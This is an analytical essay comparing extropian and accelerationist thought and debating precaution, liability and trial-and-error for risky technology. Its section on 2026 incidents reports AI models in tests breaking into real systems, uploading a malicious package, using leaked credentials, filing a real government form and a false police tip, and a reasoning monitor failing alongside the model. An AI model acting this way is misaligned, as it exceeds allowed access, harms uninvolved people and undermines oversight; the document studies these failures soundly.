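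Opinion around the movement also varies more than the *Notes* suggest. *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* quotes someone who thinks the substrate "might matter quite a bit". The speaker would upload only after personally and reversibly testing synthetic neurons, and does not see climbing the Kardashev scale as the greatest good.

People who put life extension first now have movements of their own. *Meet the Vitalists* describes Nathan Cheng telling an audience of about 80 that defeating death should be humanity's first priority. More's essay proposes "long/acc", or longevity accelerationism, which views acceleration in terms of life extension. By that standard, a technology deserves priority to the extent that it helps people live longer, and AI competes with ageing research for attention.

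Long/acc and e/acc would recommend much the same policy if AI were about to cure ageing, but Max More doubts that it is. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that More has become more cautious about the near future, while Prisco has become more hopeful. More is sceptical that large language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon, and he expects regulation and culture to slow the spread of new technology. He therefore treats biostasis as "Plan A". Prisco has not signed up for it because he cannot afford it. Prisco has also come to prefer the word "Extropian" to "transhumanist", though both men still defend morphological freedom, the right to alter one's own body.

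### Criticism and the duties of innovators

Max More contrasted practical optimism with faith. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". They may have used the word loosely, but they don't describe any observation that would count against the process. Verdon expects things to improve "on a sufficient timescale", with fluctuations along the way, so a believer can dismiss any disaster short of extinction as a fluctuation. Andreessen similarly complained that nothing could prove people who fear AI wrong.

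Verdon's public character made self-criticism even harder. He explained on Hsu's podcast that social media rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion collected at two extremes. He decided to take the extreme opposite AI safety, even if his own views lay somewhere between, and invented Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" to do it. This worked very well as publicity, but it is a bad way to find mistakes because the character can't concede a point without abandoning the extreme position he was invented to hold.

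Outside the character, Verdon does argue with opponents. He recorded the interview at a conference in Berkeley, which he called the belly of the beast, and said he wanted people there to challenge him. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presents his debate with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which would speed up technologies that protect people and decentralise power so that they arrive before dangerous ones.

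Prisco liked Verdon's description of e/acc as a framework that people can "fork", as programmers copy and alter open-source code, and he counted d/acc as the first fork. Forking lets critics make their own version but leaves the original unchanged, whereas More rewrote the extropian principles themselves when Fabulich objected to them.

E/acc kept less of the proactionary principle than of other Extropian ideas. Of the principle's ten components, e/acc's founders kept the freedom to innovate and the burden of proof that protects it. They left out the structured assessment, the devil's advocate, the consultation of people affected and the comparison of alternatives. Verdon even discourages some of this work because he believes in hyperstition. He partly blamed Anthropic's preoccupation with cyberattacks for its trouble with the government over its Fable and Mythos models. Max More wanted assessors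 to look for delayed and diffuse harms, which a company cannot do while trying not to think about them.

Two things reduce the contrast. Verdon supports liability for those who deploy a harmful AI system, which is close to More's demand for compensation. More also gave nobody the power to enforce the other duties. But More's critics could at least hold an innovator to his standard, while the *Notes* contain no similar standard.

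### For whom, and how fast

The extropians wanted longer, freer and more intelligent lives for particular people, beginning with themselves, whereas Verdon wants civilisation to last as long as possible and to be impartial about what it is made of. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which Jezos describes his side as building a "conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". An extropian would see a treatment that gave everyone alive another fifty healthy years as a triumph, but if it didn't raise energy use or intelligence, it would hardly change civilisation's place on the Kardashev scale.

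The older movement already contained the beginnings of this idea. Max More defined extropy as a property of systems, and a system's order and intelligence can rise while the people in it do badly. He avoided favoring the system over its people by calling extropy a metaphor and refusing to derive his principles from any single value. His criticism of the "will of the universe" is consistent with this. Transhumanists had always denied that a limit deserves respect because it is natural, so it would be odd for them to obey a trend because it is natural. Prisco's endorsement shows that not every extropian agreed.

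Not all accelerationists share Verdon's impartiality. Andreessen defends AI on the grounds that it could save lives. Verdon himself hopes for a "symbiotic outcome" between people and machines, and wants everyone to own a personal AI that works as an extension of its owner. The change of beneficiary is therefore much clearer in the founding theory than in the arguments accelerationists make to the public.

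Speed and freedom conflict when people use their freedom in ways that slow building, though the two are easy to confuse while regulation is the main obstacle. A landowner may refuse to sell land for a power line, a town may vote against a data centre, and a worker may decline a brain implant that would make her more productive. By More's principle of self-direction, at least the landowner and the worker are exercising the same freedom as the inventor. More valued technology only as a means, but someone who values speed above all has a reason to overrule the landowner, the town and the worker.

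Verdon hasn't asked anyone to overrule them. But when Hsu asked what he would advise a young man frightened by AI, Verdon said the young man should work out which of his possible actions would do most to move civilisation up the Kardashev scale, and "follow the Kardashev gradient" of his life. Max More would have started with what the young man wanted to become.

### Mostly AI

Prisco wrote in Turing Church in 2023 that e/acc was mostly about AI for the moment, but he thought it was really about everything the mailing list used to discuss, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, uploading and space. Verdon's interests are still that broad. In 2026 he talked about nuclear fusion, designer drugs and a swarm of solar-powered computers around the sun.

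The accelerationists narrowed their focus to AI partly for political reasons, because it was the technology their opponents wanted to slow. Verdon gives another reason, which is that AI produces other technologies. If it can do the research on fusion and ageing, accelerationists can concentrate on AI and still pursue the same range of goals. This argument has an extropian precedent in Yudkowsky's 1999 wish for AI to be developed before nanotechnology.

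### The state

The founding texts of both movements express distrust of the state. Verdon wants to extend the First Amendment's protection of free speech to what machines write, alongside his "Second Amendment" for computing power. He fears that whoever controls the only powerful AI could quietly decide what everyone else believes. The extropians who wrote about electronic cash and private communication would have understood this fear well.

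The political wing has been less consistent. Its donors support federal pre-emption of the states' AI laws. It would be unfair to call every use of politics a betrayal, since people who want fewer rules have to win votes, and More himself wanted the rule of law. Nobody offered the extropians a friendly administration or a super PAC with $125 million, so there is little evidence of whether they would have resisted.

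The movement's name has faded, but its policies have advanced. According to *the slow death of the accelerationist* (2026), the movement is mostly dead, and people on Twitter and technology podcasts hardly mention it. Verdon considers its campaign against over-regulation a success. "We won, right?" he said on Hsu's podcast, and added "at least for now".

In the same interview Verdon said that Anthropic had lost control of its own model to the Trump administration, which had used it for warfare and stopped other customers from having it. He also said he was aligned with the administration, and called its AI policy good so far and inclined towards deregulation. He blamed Anthropic for concentrating so much capability in one place, and thought the episode would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had equally powerful models. More named the State as a source of coercion in 1996, and at that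 time he would probably have blamed the government first.

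## Can trial and error work when one failure could be final?

More's proactionary principle and Verdon's praise of variance both rely on trial and error. Hardly anyone objects to using it for cars, medicines or software, but Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody could correct an existential disaster.

More could accept that and still recommend trials, because a small failure may teach people how to avoid a final one. His critics could agree that trial and error made the modern world but still refuse a trial whose failure could be final. They disagree about whether smaller failures will come first, and whether people will notice them in time and learn enough from them.

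### Fifty trials

Suppose a civilisation tries fifty powerful technologies one after another, and each has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving all fifty is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. The chance of survival falls below 50 per cent after 69 trials and below 1 per cent after 500.

Larger gains don't change this. If every successful trial doubles the civilisation's wealth, fifty successes multiply it by about a million billion. Each further trial multiplies *expected* wealth by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so anyone who maximises expected wealth will keep going until ruin is almost certain. An investor with fifty start-ups can rely on averages because the successes cover the losses from the failures, but a civilisation has only one history, and nothing in it can make up for extinction.

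But the calculation assumes that people learn nothing from each trial. If each trial teaches them enough to cut the risk of the next by a tenth, from 1 per cent to 0.9 and then to 0.81, the chance of surviving fifty trials rises to about 90 per cent, and any number of further trials would barely lower it. The calculation also assumes that refusing the trials is safe. If the civilisation has a 1 per cent chance per period of dying from another cause that one of the new technologies could prevent, refusing may be the worse choice.

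Experience alone cannot show that a risk of ruin is low. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand per trial, people would need about 3,000 trials without a disaster. If the true risk were 1 per cent, they would almost certainly not live to finish them. They have to learn instead from theory, tests and failures small enough to survive.

### More's eight conditions and Wood's four routes

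In 2023 More applied the proactionary principle to AI in an essay called *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. He thought people frightened of AI were neglecting its potential benefits, and he doubted that the disaster they feared was likely. He borrowed the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that must all hold for AI to destroy humanity. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic (able to pursue goals by itself), be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. As an illustration, if each condition had a 50 per cent chance (not More's figure), the chance of all eight would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent.

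The futurist Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that More was multiplying where he should have been adding. Somebody might misconfigure an AI or hack it, its design might be flawed, it might meet conditions its makers never expected, or it might interact badly with other AIs. Four independent routes to disaster at 5 per cent each give 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. (Plain addition gives 20 per cent, because it counts twice the cases in which two routes both lead to disaster.)

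Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Multiplying gives the chance of disaster by one particular route, and Wood's method gives the chance of disaster by any route. The two can be combined, since a route with a 5 per cent chance might need four conditions at 50 per cent and a fifth at 80. Somebody deciding whether to build the technology needs the total chance, because ruin is equally final by every route. More's list is better for choosing safeguards, because if a disaster needs all eight conditions, engineers can prevent it by reliably blocking any one of them.

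More replied three days later in the comments on Wood's blog. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up listing his own obstacles to disaster without doing the arithmetic. He still thought a list of obstacles suited the specific scenario of AI doom, but he agreed that adding "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks.

Neither number is very reliable. More's conditions are not independent, because an AI that is intelligent and agentic is more likely to be able to deceive people. If the first two conditions have a 50 per cent chance each, and the other six have a 90 per cent chance each once those two hold, the result is 13 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. By 2026 AI agents clearly existed and acted in the world, and a swarm of them had hacked Hugging Face, so it is hard to see why a dangerous AI would have to be unique.

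Wood's argument has the same problem. If all four routes depend on the same careless company, the total could be as low as 5 per cent. Wood also wrote that humanity's demise would come from adverse developments in two or more factors together. If at least two of four independent factors at 5 per cent had to go wrong, the chance would be 1.4 per cent. Nobody knows how the failures are connected, and different assumptions about this change the answer more than tenfold.

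Wood's other two objections were about policy. He thought More offered only a choice between stopping and rushing. He compared this to travellers at a dangerous river who think they must turn back or jump in, when they could look for a place to build a bridge. More denied this. The measures he recommended would slow AI compared with doing nothing, and he wanted AI companies to be held responsible for the harm they did.

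Wood also thought regulators could tell harm from ruin, letting people make local mistakes and learn from them, and being strict only where a failure might be global. More replied that it is easy to say regulation need not be harmful, but that real agencies have bad incentives and the industries they regulate capture them. He cited America's nuclear regulator as an example. His reply is a reason to distrust a central AI department, but it doesn't refute the distinction between harm and ruin, which a judge or an insurer could draw instead of an official.

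### Ruin as a special case

*The Precautionary Principle*, a 2014 paper by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about probability and risk, with Rupert Read and three other colleagues, makes the fullest argument for treating ruin separately. They limit precaution to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone, and leave everything else to ordinary risk management. Where such harm is possible, they argue that nobody should go ahead without near-certainty that the activity is safe, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it, the reverse of More's default. They exclude nuclear power stations, since even a terrible accident affects one region, but include genetically modified crops, because plants reproduce, spread and grow all over the world.

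Their case rests partly on the repeated-trials calculation and partly on the limits of what small failures can teach. The heights of a thousand people are a good guide to how tall the next one could be, but a thousand ordinary days on a stock market are little help in estimating the worst crash. When rare extremes do most of the damage, a long record of minor losses can be misleading. If AI accidents are like that, a society could study hundreds of them carefully and still be unprepared for the worst one.

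The usual objection is that this reasoning could forbid anything. If ruin counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit, and nobody can prove that a new technology carries no chance of it. The same reasoning would forbid caution, because a society that refuses new technology may be unable to stop an asteroid or a pandemic. Since either choice could end in ruin, the reasoning can't decide between them.

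Taleb and colleagues reply that crossing a road may kill the pedestrian but cannot kill everyone, so precaution in their sense does not apply. That answers most everyday cases, but their example of genetically modified crops shows that deciding when precaution applies can still take much judgement. A new maize plant could cause a worldwide collapse only through several doubtful steps, and farmers have grown such crops since the 1990s. By the stock-market argument, thirty years without a disaster prove little. It is then hard to say what evidence would satisfy them, and Andreessen makes the same complaint about people who fear AI.

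A weaker form of the argument still holds. People can compare the probability of ruin under each option, as in Bostrom's Maxipok rule, and count a threat only if there is a believable mechanism for it. The mechanism is more believable for advanced AI than for maize, because software can reach thousands of places within minutes and an AI agent can react to attempts to stop it. But a program that reads X-rays cannot cause ruin outside the hospital. The argument therefore supports strict rules for a few of the most capable systems and gives no reason to delay the rest.

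### Damages nobody could collect

In his answer to Wood, More says he prefers existing liability law, including product recalls, along with property and contract law and insurance. Their advantage over an agency is that nobody has to predict which designs are dangerous. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will look for the dangers itself and spend up to the amount it expects to lose on prevention.

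This fails when the damage is ruinous, as Joy had warned. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $100 million. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. After an extinction, there would be no court or plaintiff. Insurance doesn't solve this, because insurers have limited funds too. Nuclear power, More's example of bad regulation, has the same problem. In 1957 Congress capped the liability of nuclear operators because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents.

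In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI causes a lesser accident that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay for the actual harm, plus punitive damages for the larger risk it ran. Suppose the system above, with its expected loss of $100 million from a catastrophe, has a 1 in 20 chance of causing such an accident, with $20 million of harm. The court would add punitive damages of $100 million divided by 1/20, or $2 billion. The developer's expected punitive damages would then equal the expected loss to the world, giving it a reason to prevent the catastrophe even though nobody could sue afterwards. Weil would also make developers liable without proof of negligence and require them to carry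 insurance.

This is a clever repair, and it needs no agency of the kind More distrusts. But the court would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, assumed here to be 1 in 100,000, and lawyers could probably find expert witnesses to support any figure. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and here they are a hundred times the compensation. The remedy also works worst for the greatest dangers. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would be $200 billion, twice what the company is worth.

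Above all, Weil's approach depends on the lesser accident happening first and somebody noticing it. If a system behaved well until it was too powerful to stop, a court would never have the chance to act.

### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom's idea of differential technological development is to change which technologies arrive first, a middle course between going ahead and holding back. Suppose engineered pathogens will be easy to make in five years, and a good defence, such as vaccines that factories can produce within weeks, will take ten. If each unprotected year has a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the five-year gap carries a risk of about 10 per cent. Doubling the speed of everything would halve the gap and lower the risk to about 5 per cent, while doubling the speed of the defence alone would close the gap.

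An accelerationist could fairly point out that general acceleration helps in this example, but it helps only because the danger builds up year by year. If the main risk is a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligence, reaching it sooner does not reduce the risk. Doubling the speed of laboratories also doesn't double the speed of hospitals and legislatures.

Buterin turned the idea into a programme in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done far more good than harm, but made an exception of AI, which could displace humans as the most capable beings on earth. He proposed d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted faster progress on vaccines, air filters and early detection of outbreaks, on software that mathematicians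 can prove correct, and on tools that help people judge what they read, such as the notes Twitter users attach to misleading posts.

Bostrom had left unresolved the danger of an authority strong enough to stop progress permanently, and Buterin's answer was decentralisation. Filtered air and secure software, for example, protect people without putting anyone in charge of them.

In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin was less sure that defence would be ready in time if powerful AI came soon. He discussed liability for users, deployers and developers as a first step, and suggested preparing a "soft pause" in case that was not enough. The pause could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new permission every week from three international bodies, and the permission would cover every chip or none, so that nobody could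 make exceptions. This is an ingenious way to limit the power of whoever controls the chips, but manufacturers would have to build this control into them before most governments agreed that it might be needed.

The main objection to steering is that defence and attack often use the same technology. Scientists who design vaccines study how pathogens infect people, and a program that finds flaws in software is equally useful to the software's owner and to an attacker. Anthropic's Mythos models are a good test of this objection. According to a reply from Amodei, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, he says, it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work, and many companies secured their systems before everyone else had comparable tools. If so, steering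 worked by giving defenders the technology first, rather than by developing a different technology for defence.

That kind of steering is in tension with decentralisation, because somebody has to choose the defenders. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), expects the first very large AI-assisted terrorist attack to involve either a badly safeguarded closed model or a model with open weights. Once a model's weights are open, its developer can no longer filter requests or watch for misuse. Air filters serve both of Buterin's aims, defence and decentralisation, but the two aims may require opposite policies for the most capable AI models.

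In his own work, Casper tries to learn from disasters before they happen. He and his colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center wrote a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how. They focused on attacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and hoped at least to help prevent a second or third such attack.

### Small failures in 2026

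AI companies had enough accidents in 2026 to test whether people notice small failures and learn from them. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its test runs. It began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It found that three Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

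In the worst case, which Anthropic described in a later assessment, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) added milder cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts several of them. One model got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and finished its calculations there. Another submitted a real government form when the practice copy was unavailable. Claude Haiku 4.5, doing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia's police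 a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

An optimist can say this is how trial and error should work. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* compares such episodes to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to extremes to find where it fails, and says there is no clear evidence that released models with reasonable safeguards are dangerously misaligned. Nobody died, and the companies changed what they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. In October the Trump administration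 began requiring AI companies to notify people affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

The models also improved. When Anthropic rebuilt a test of this kind in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. That is much faster than an improvement of a tenth per trial. Anthropic is cautious about the result, though, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

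The dates support a gloomier reading. While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that its July search had missed. It had happened in January, in an exercise built by the same partner and with the same kind of misconfiguration. The other break-ins the company knew of began in April. If anybody had noticed the January failure within a few weeks, the later ones could have been avoided. The company kept testing more capable models in the same faulty setting. The false police tip went unnoticed for over two months, from 18 July to 28 September.

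The test-flight comparison fails here because a test pilot knows he is flying, whereas Anthropic's staff believed their models had no internet access. The owners of the fifteen systems had not agreed to take part either. Not every case came from a test of the models' limits. In one, a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model got into a state agency's database without paying the fee.

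Learning from a failure also requires explaining it correctly. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, by models that seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and making the evidence clearer did not meaningfully change its behavior until the proof was unambiguous. The company now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and admitted that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the company had meanwhile given Congress the misconfiguration explanation in a letter it later walked back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, according to thezvi.

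The incidents also bear on the case for layered safeguards, which Sandberg thought might be enough when he debated Yudkowsky in January, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main break-ins. The new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it, like the model, accepted the argument that the model was in a simulation, so two layers failed for the same reason. The incidents were still fairly easy to reconstruct because the models wrote down their reasoning and, as far as Anthropic could find, never tried to hide what they had done. A second search, through about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. An expert quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that the leading companies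 have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats under different headings. It rates severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Taleb and colleagues would not accept this as near-certainty of safety. Max More might respond that a company could not honestly write anything else about a problem it has not detected.

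METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but asked for no redactions.

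If they are right, the trials of 2026 were survivable mostly because the models were weak, and that protection shrinks as models become more capable. The odds in the fifty-trial calculation improve only if people learn faster than the danger grows. A warning threshold set in advance is meant to keep them from falling behind, but it works only if they can tell when a model has crossed it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

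## Does delay cost more than it prevents?

People need time to learn how a dangerous technology fails, but anyone who asks for more time has to consider the harm that delay causes. Both More and Andreessen complained that advocates of caution overlook this harm, partly because its victims are harder to notice. A death caused by a bad drug can be traced to the drug and may lead to a lawsuit, while a patient who dies before a good drug arrives looks like any other victim of the disease. It is plausible that officials who fear blame therefore tend to wait too long, but that doesn't show that delay does more harm than it prevents.

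### Medicines, rice and reactors

In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from faster approvals and lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. By these estimates, the gain was at least two and a half times the loss.

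But companies still had to run their trials. The reform shortened the time officials spent reading the results, so it is evidence against slow review, not against testing. Testing has also had successes. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more data on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American.

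The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting useful ones. Regulators usually accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the paper puts the best limit above 20 per cent.

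Golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, is the critics' favourite example. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life to a decade of delay. They assumed that farmers could have started planting the rice soon after 2000. But the first version supplied little vitamin A, and in later field trials the improved rice yielded less than local varieties. Plant breeding therefore caused some of the delay, although strict rules on field trials also slow breeding.

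The evidence on nuclear power is stronger, because researchers can observe what replaced it. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data to estimate how power stations would have run if Germany had not closed reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Coal replaced much of the lost power, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The total cost was about $12 billion a year, far more than the largest estimates of what Germany saved by reducing accident risk and waste.

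Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found a different effect in Japan, where closing reactors raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less and at least 1,280 more of them died of cold between 2011 and 2014. Both studies are good evidence against closing working reactors in a panic, but weaker evidence about whether governments should delay a technology nobody has used yet.

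### Lead, asbestos and CFCs

Allowing a technology too early can also harm people. In 1924 five workers at an American refinery died after exposure to the lead compound it was making for petrol. Doctors warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public, but sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926 after a short suspension, and the United States did not finish banning it for cars until 1996. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) combined blood tests with records of petrol use and estimated that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each.

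British factory inspectors reported the dangers of asbestos in 1898, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. According to a Dutch estimate in the European Environment Agency's first volume on late warnings (2001), a ban in 1965, when the link to a deadly cancer was plausible but unproven, would have avoided some 34,000 victims and 19 billion euros in costs.

Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and no reasonable test at the time would have revealed that they destroy ozone. Chemists proposed the mechanism in 1974, and governments agreed to cut production in 1987, before scientists had settled all the details. In a simulation by Newman and colleagues (2009), uncontrolled growth in CFC use would have destroyed two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065. Neither More's proactionary principle nor most versions of precaution would have stopped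 CFCs in 1930, but the case supports acting when scientists can explain well how a harm would happen, before the damage is complete.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Anyone can pick examples that support their view, so a systematic count would be better evidence. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators or campaigners of overreacting. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The totals for each verdict are as follows.

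| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, asbestos in schools, the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| No government acted | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, corn blight |

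Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution. Four false alarms in 88 cases is strikingly few, but the number depends largely on how a false alarm is defined. If a regulator restricts a product on thin evidence and scientists never settle the matter, the case counts as unsettled, so it never counts against the regulator. Of the 32 cases where it became clear whether the risk was real, four were false alarms, or one in eight.

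In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox attacked an earlier version of the study for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objected, for example, to treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and published the full list so others could try.

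A more basic problem is that they ask whether a risk was real, while More asks whether the benefits of restricting it outweighed the harms. A rule against a real but small risk can still cause more deaths than it prevents. On nuclear power, they rightly note that American orders were collapsing before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Utilities had deferred 122 of 191 projects by late 1975, mainly because of inflation and weak demand. But they do not count the deaths caused by burning coal instead.

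Also, only one of the four false alarms, food irradiation, resembles the delays that More complained about. The FDA approved no new uses of it for nearly twenty years. The saccharin case was about a warning label. The other two, swine flu and corn blight, did not involve restricting a technology. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu epidemic that never came. It vaccinated 40 million people before doctors reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. In the corn blight case, officials had farmers plant extra corn.

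The list is not a random sample either, because most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. It also cannot include products that companies abandoned because approval looked too expensive. The European Environment Agency's own case studies have the opposite bias. By its count, only five of the 34 describe precautionary action, and the rest mostly describe warnings that people ignored. We cannot use either collection to estimate how often regulators err in each direction.

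### What the record can show about AI

The evidence on drug review applies most directly to ordinary uses of AI, such as programs that read medical scans. Regulators can test such a program, observe its failures and count the patients who would benefit, as they can with a new medicine. The evidence is therefore a good reason to approve these programs quickly once they pass their tests.

The history of lead and asbestos is a poor guide to superintelligence. The case against those materials rested on sick workers, and regulators' main mistake was to ignore them. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives three reasons why similar evidence may not exist for superintelligent AI. If people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing argument would probably also lead people to prevent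 the disaster, and anyone who works out a detailed route has good reason not to publish it. These points don't show that the danger is real, since someone could use them to excuse any vague fear. But they show that waiting for the kind of evidence that existed for asbestos is not a neutral policy, because that evidence may never come.

The benefits are just as uncertain. Nobody can yet measure what a superintelligence would do for patients, as researchers who studied drug approvals could for each drug. Historical cases can't settle how large the benefits or the harms would be, so economists and philosophers have used models whose assumptions are at least explicit.

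### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with a calculation that might appeal to accelerationists because it seems to make speed the highest priority. If humanity's descendants could settle the surrounding cluster of galaxies, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even if all of them are biological.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of its value, which is about what is gained by cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A utilitarian who counts future people fully should therefore accept a delay of up to 10 million years to reduce the risk by that much.

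Safety today has astronomical value under this argument only if people expect the danger to pass and the future to be long. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) presents a challenge by the philosopher David Thorstad, who points out that people who think extinction likely this century often expect later centuries to be dangerous too. Suppose each century carries the same risk r and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, so at a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. Removing this century's risk completely raises the expected value to v/r, a gain of v, or one century's worth of value.

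Bostrom's calculation also leaves out the dangers of waiting. If other threats carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, then one percentage point of safety justifies about ten years of delay instead of 10 million, though ten years is still a long time for an AI company.

### Growth as a way out of danger

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, build on the point that waiting has its own dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) distinguishes state risk, which comes from existing technologies, from transition risk, which comes from introducing new ones. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk every year, whereas an experiment that might go wrong poses a transition risk once.

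Speed reduces state risk, as in the example of engineered pathogens and vaccines, because a faster civilisation spends less time in danger. A civilisation that stops partway through a dangerous stage faces the risk forever, so it will eventually suffer a catastrophe. If no later stage is safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make it more likely.

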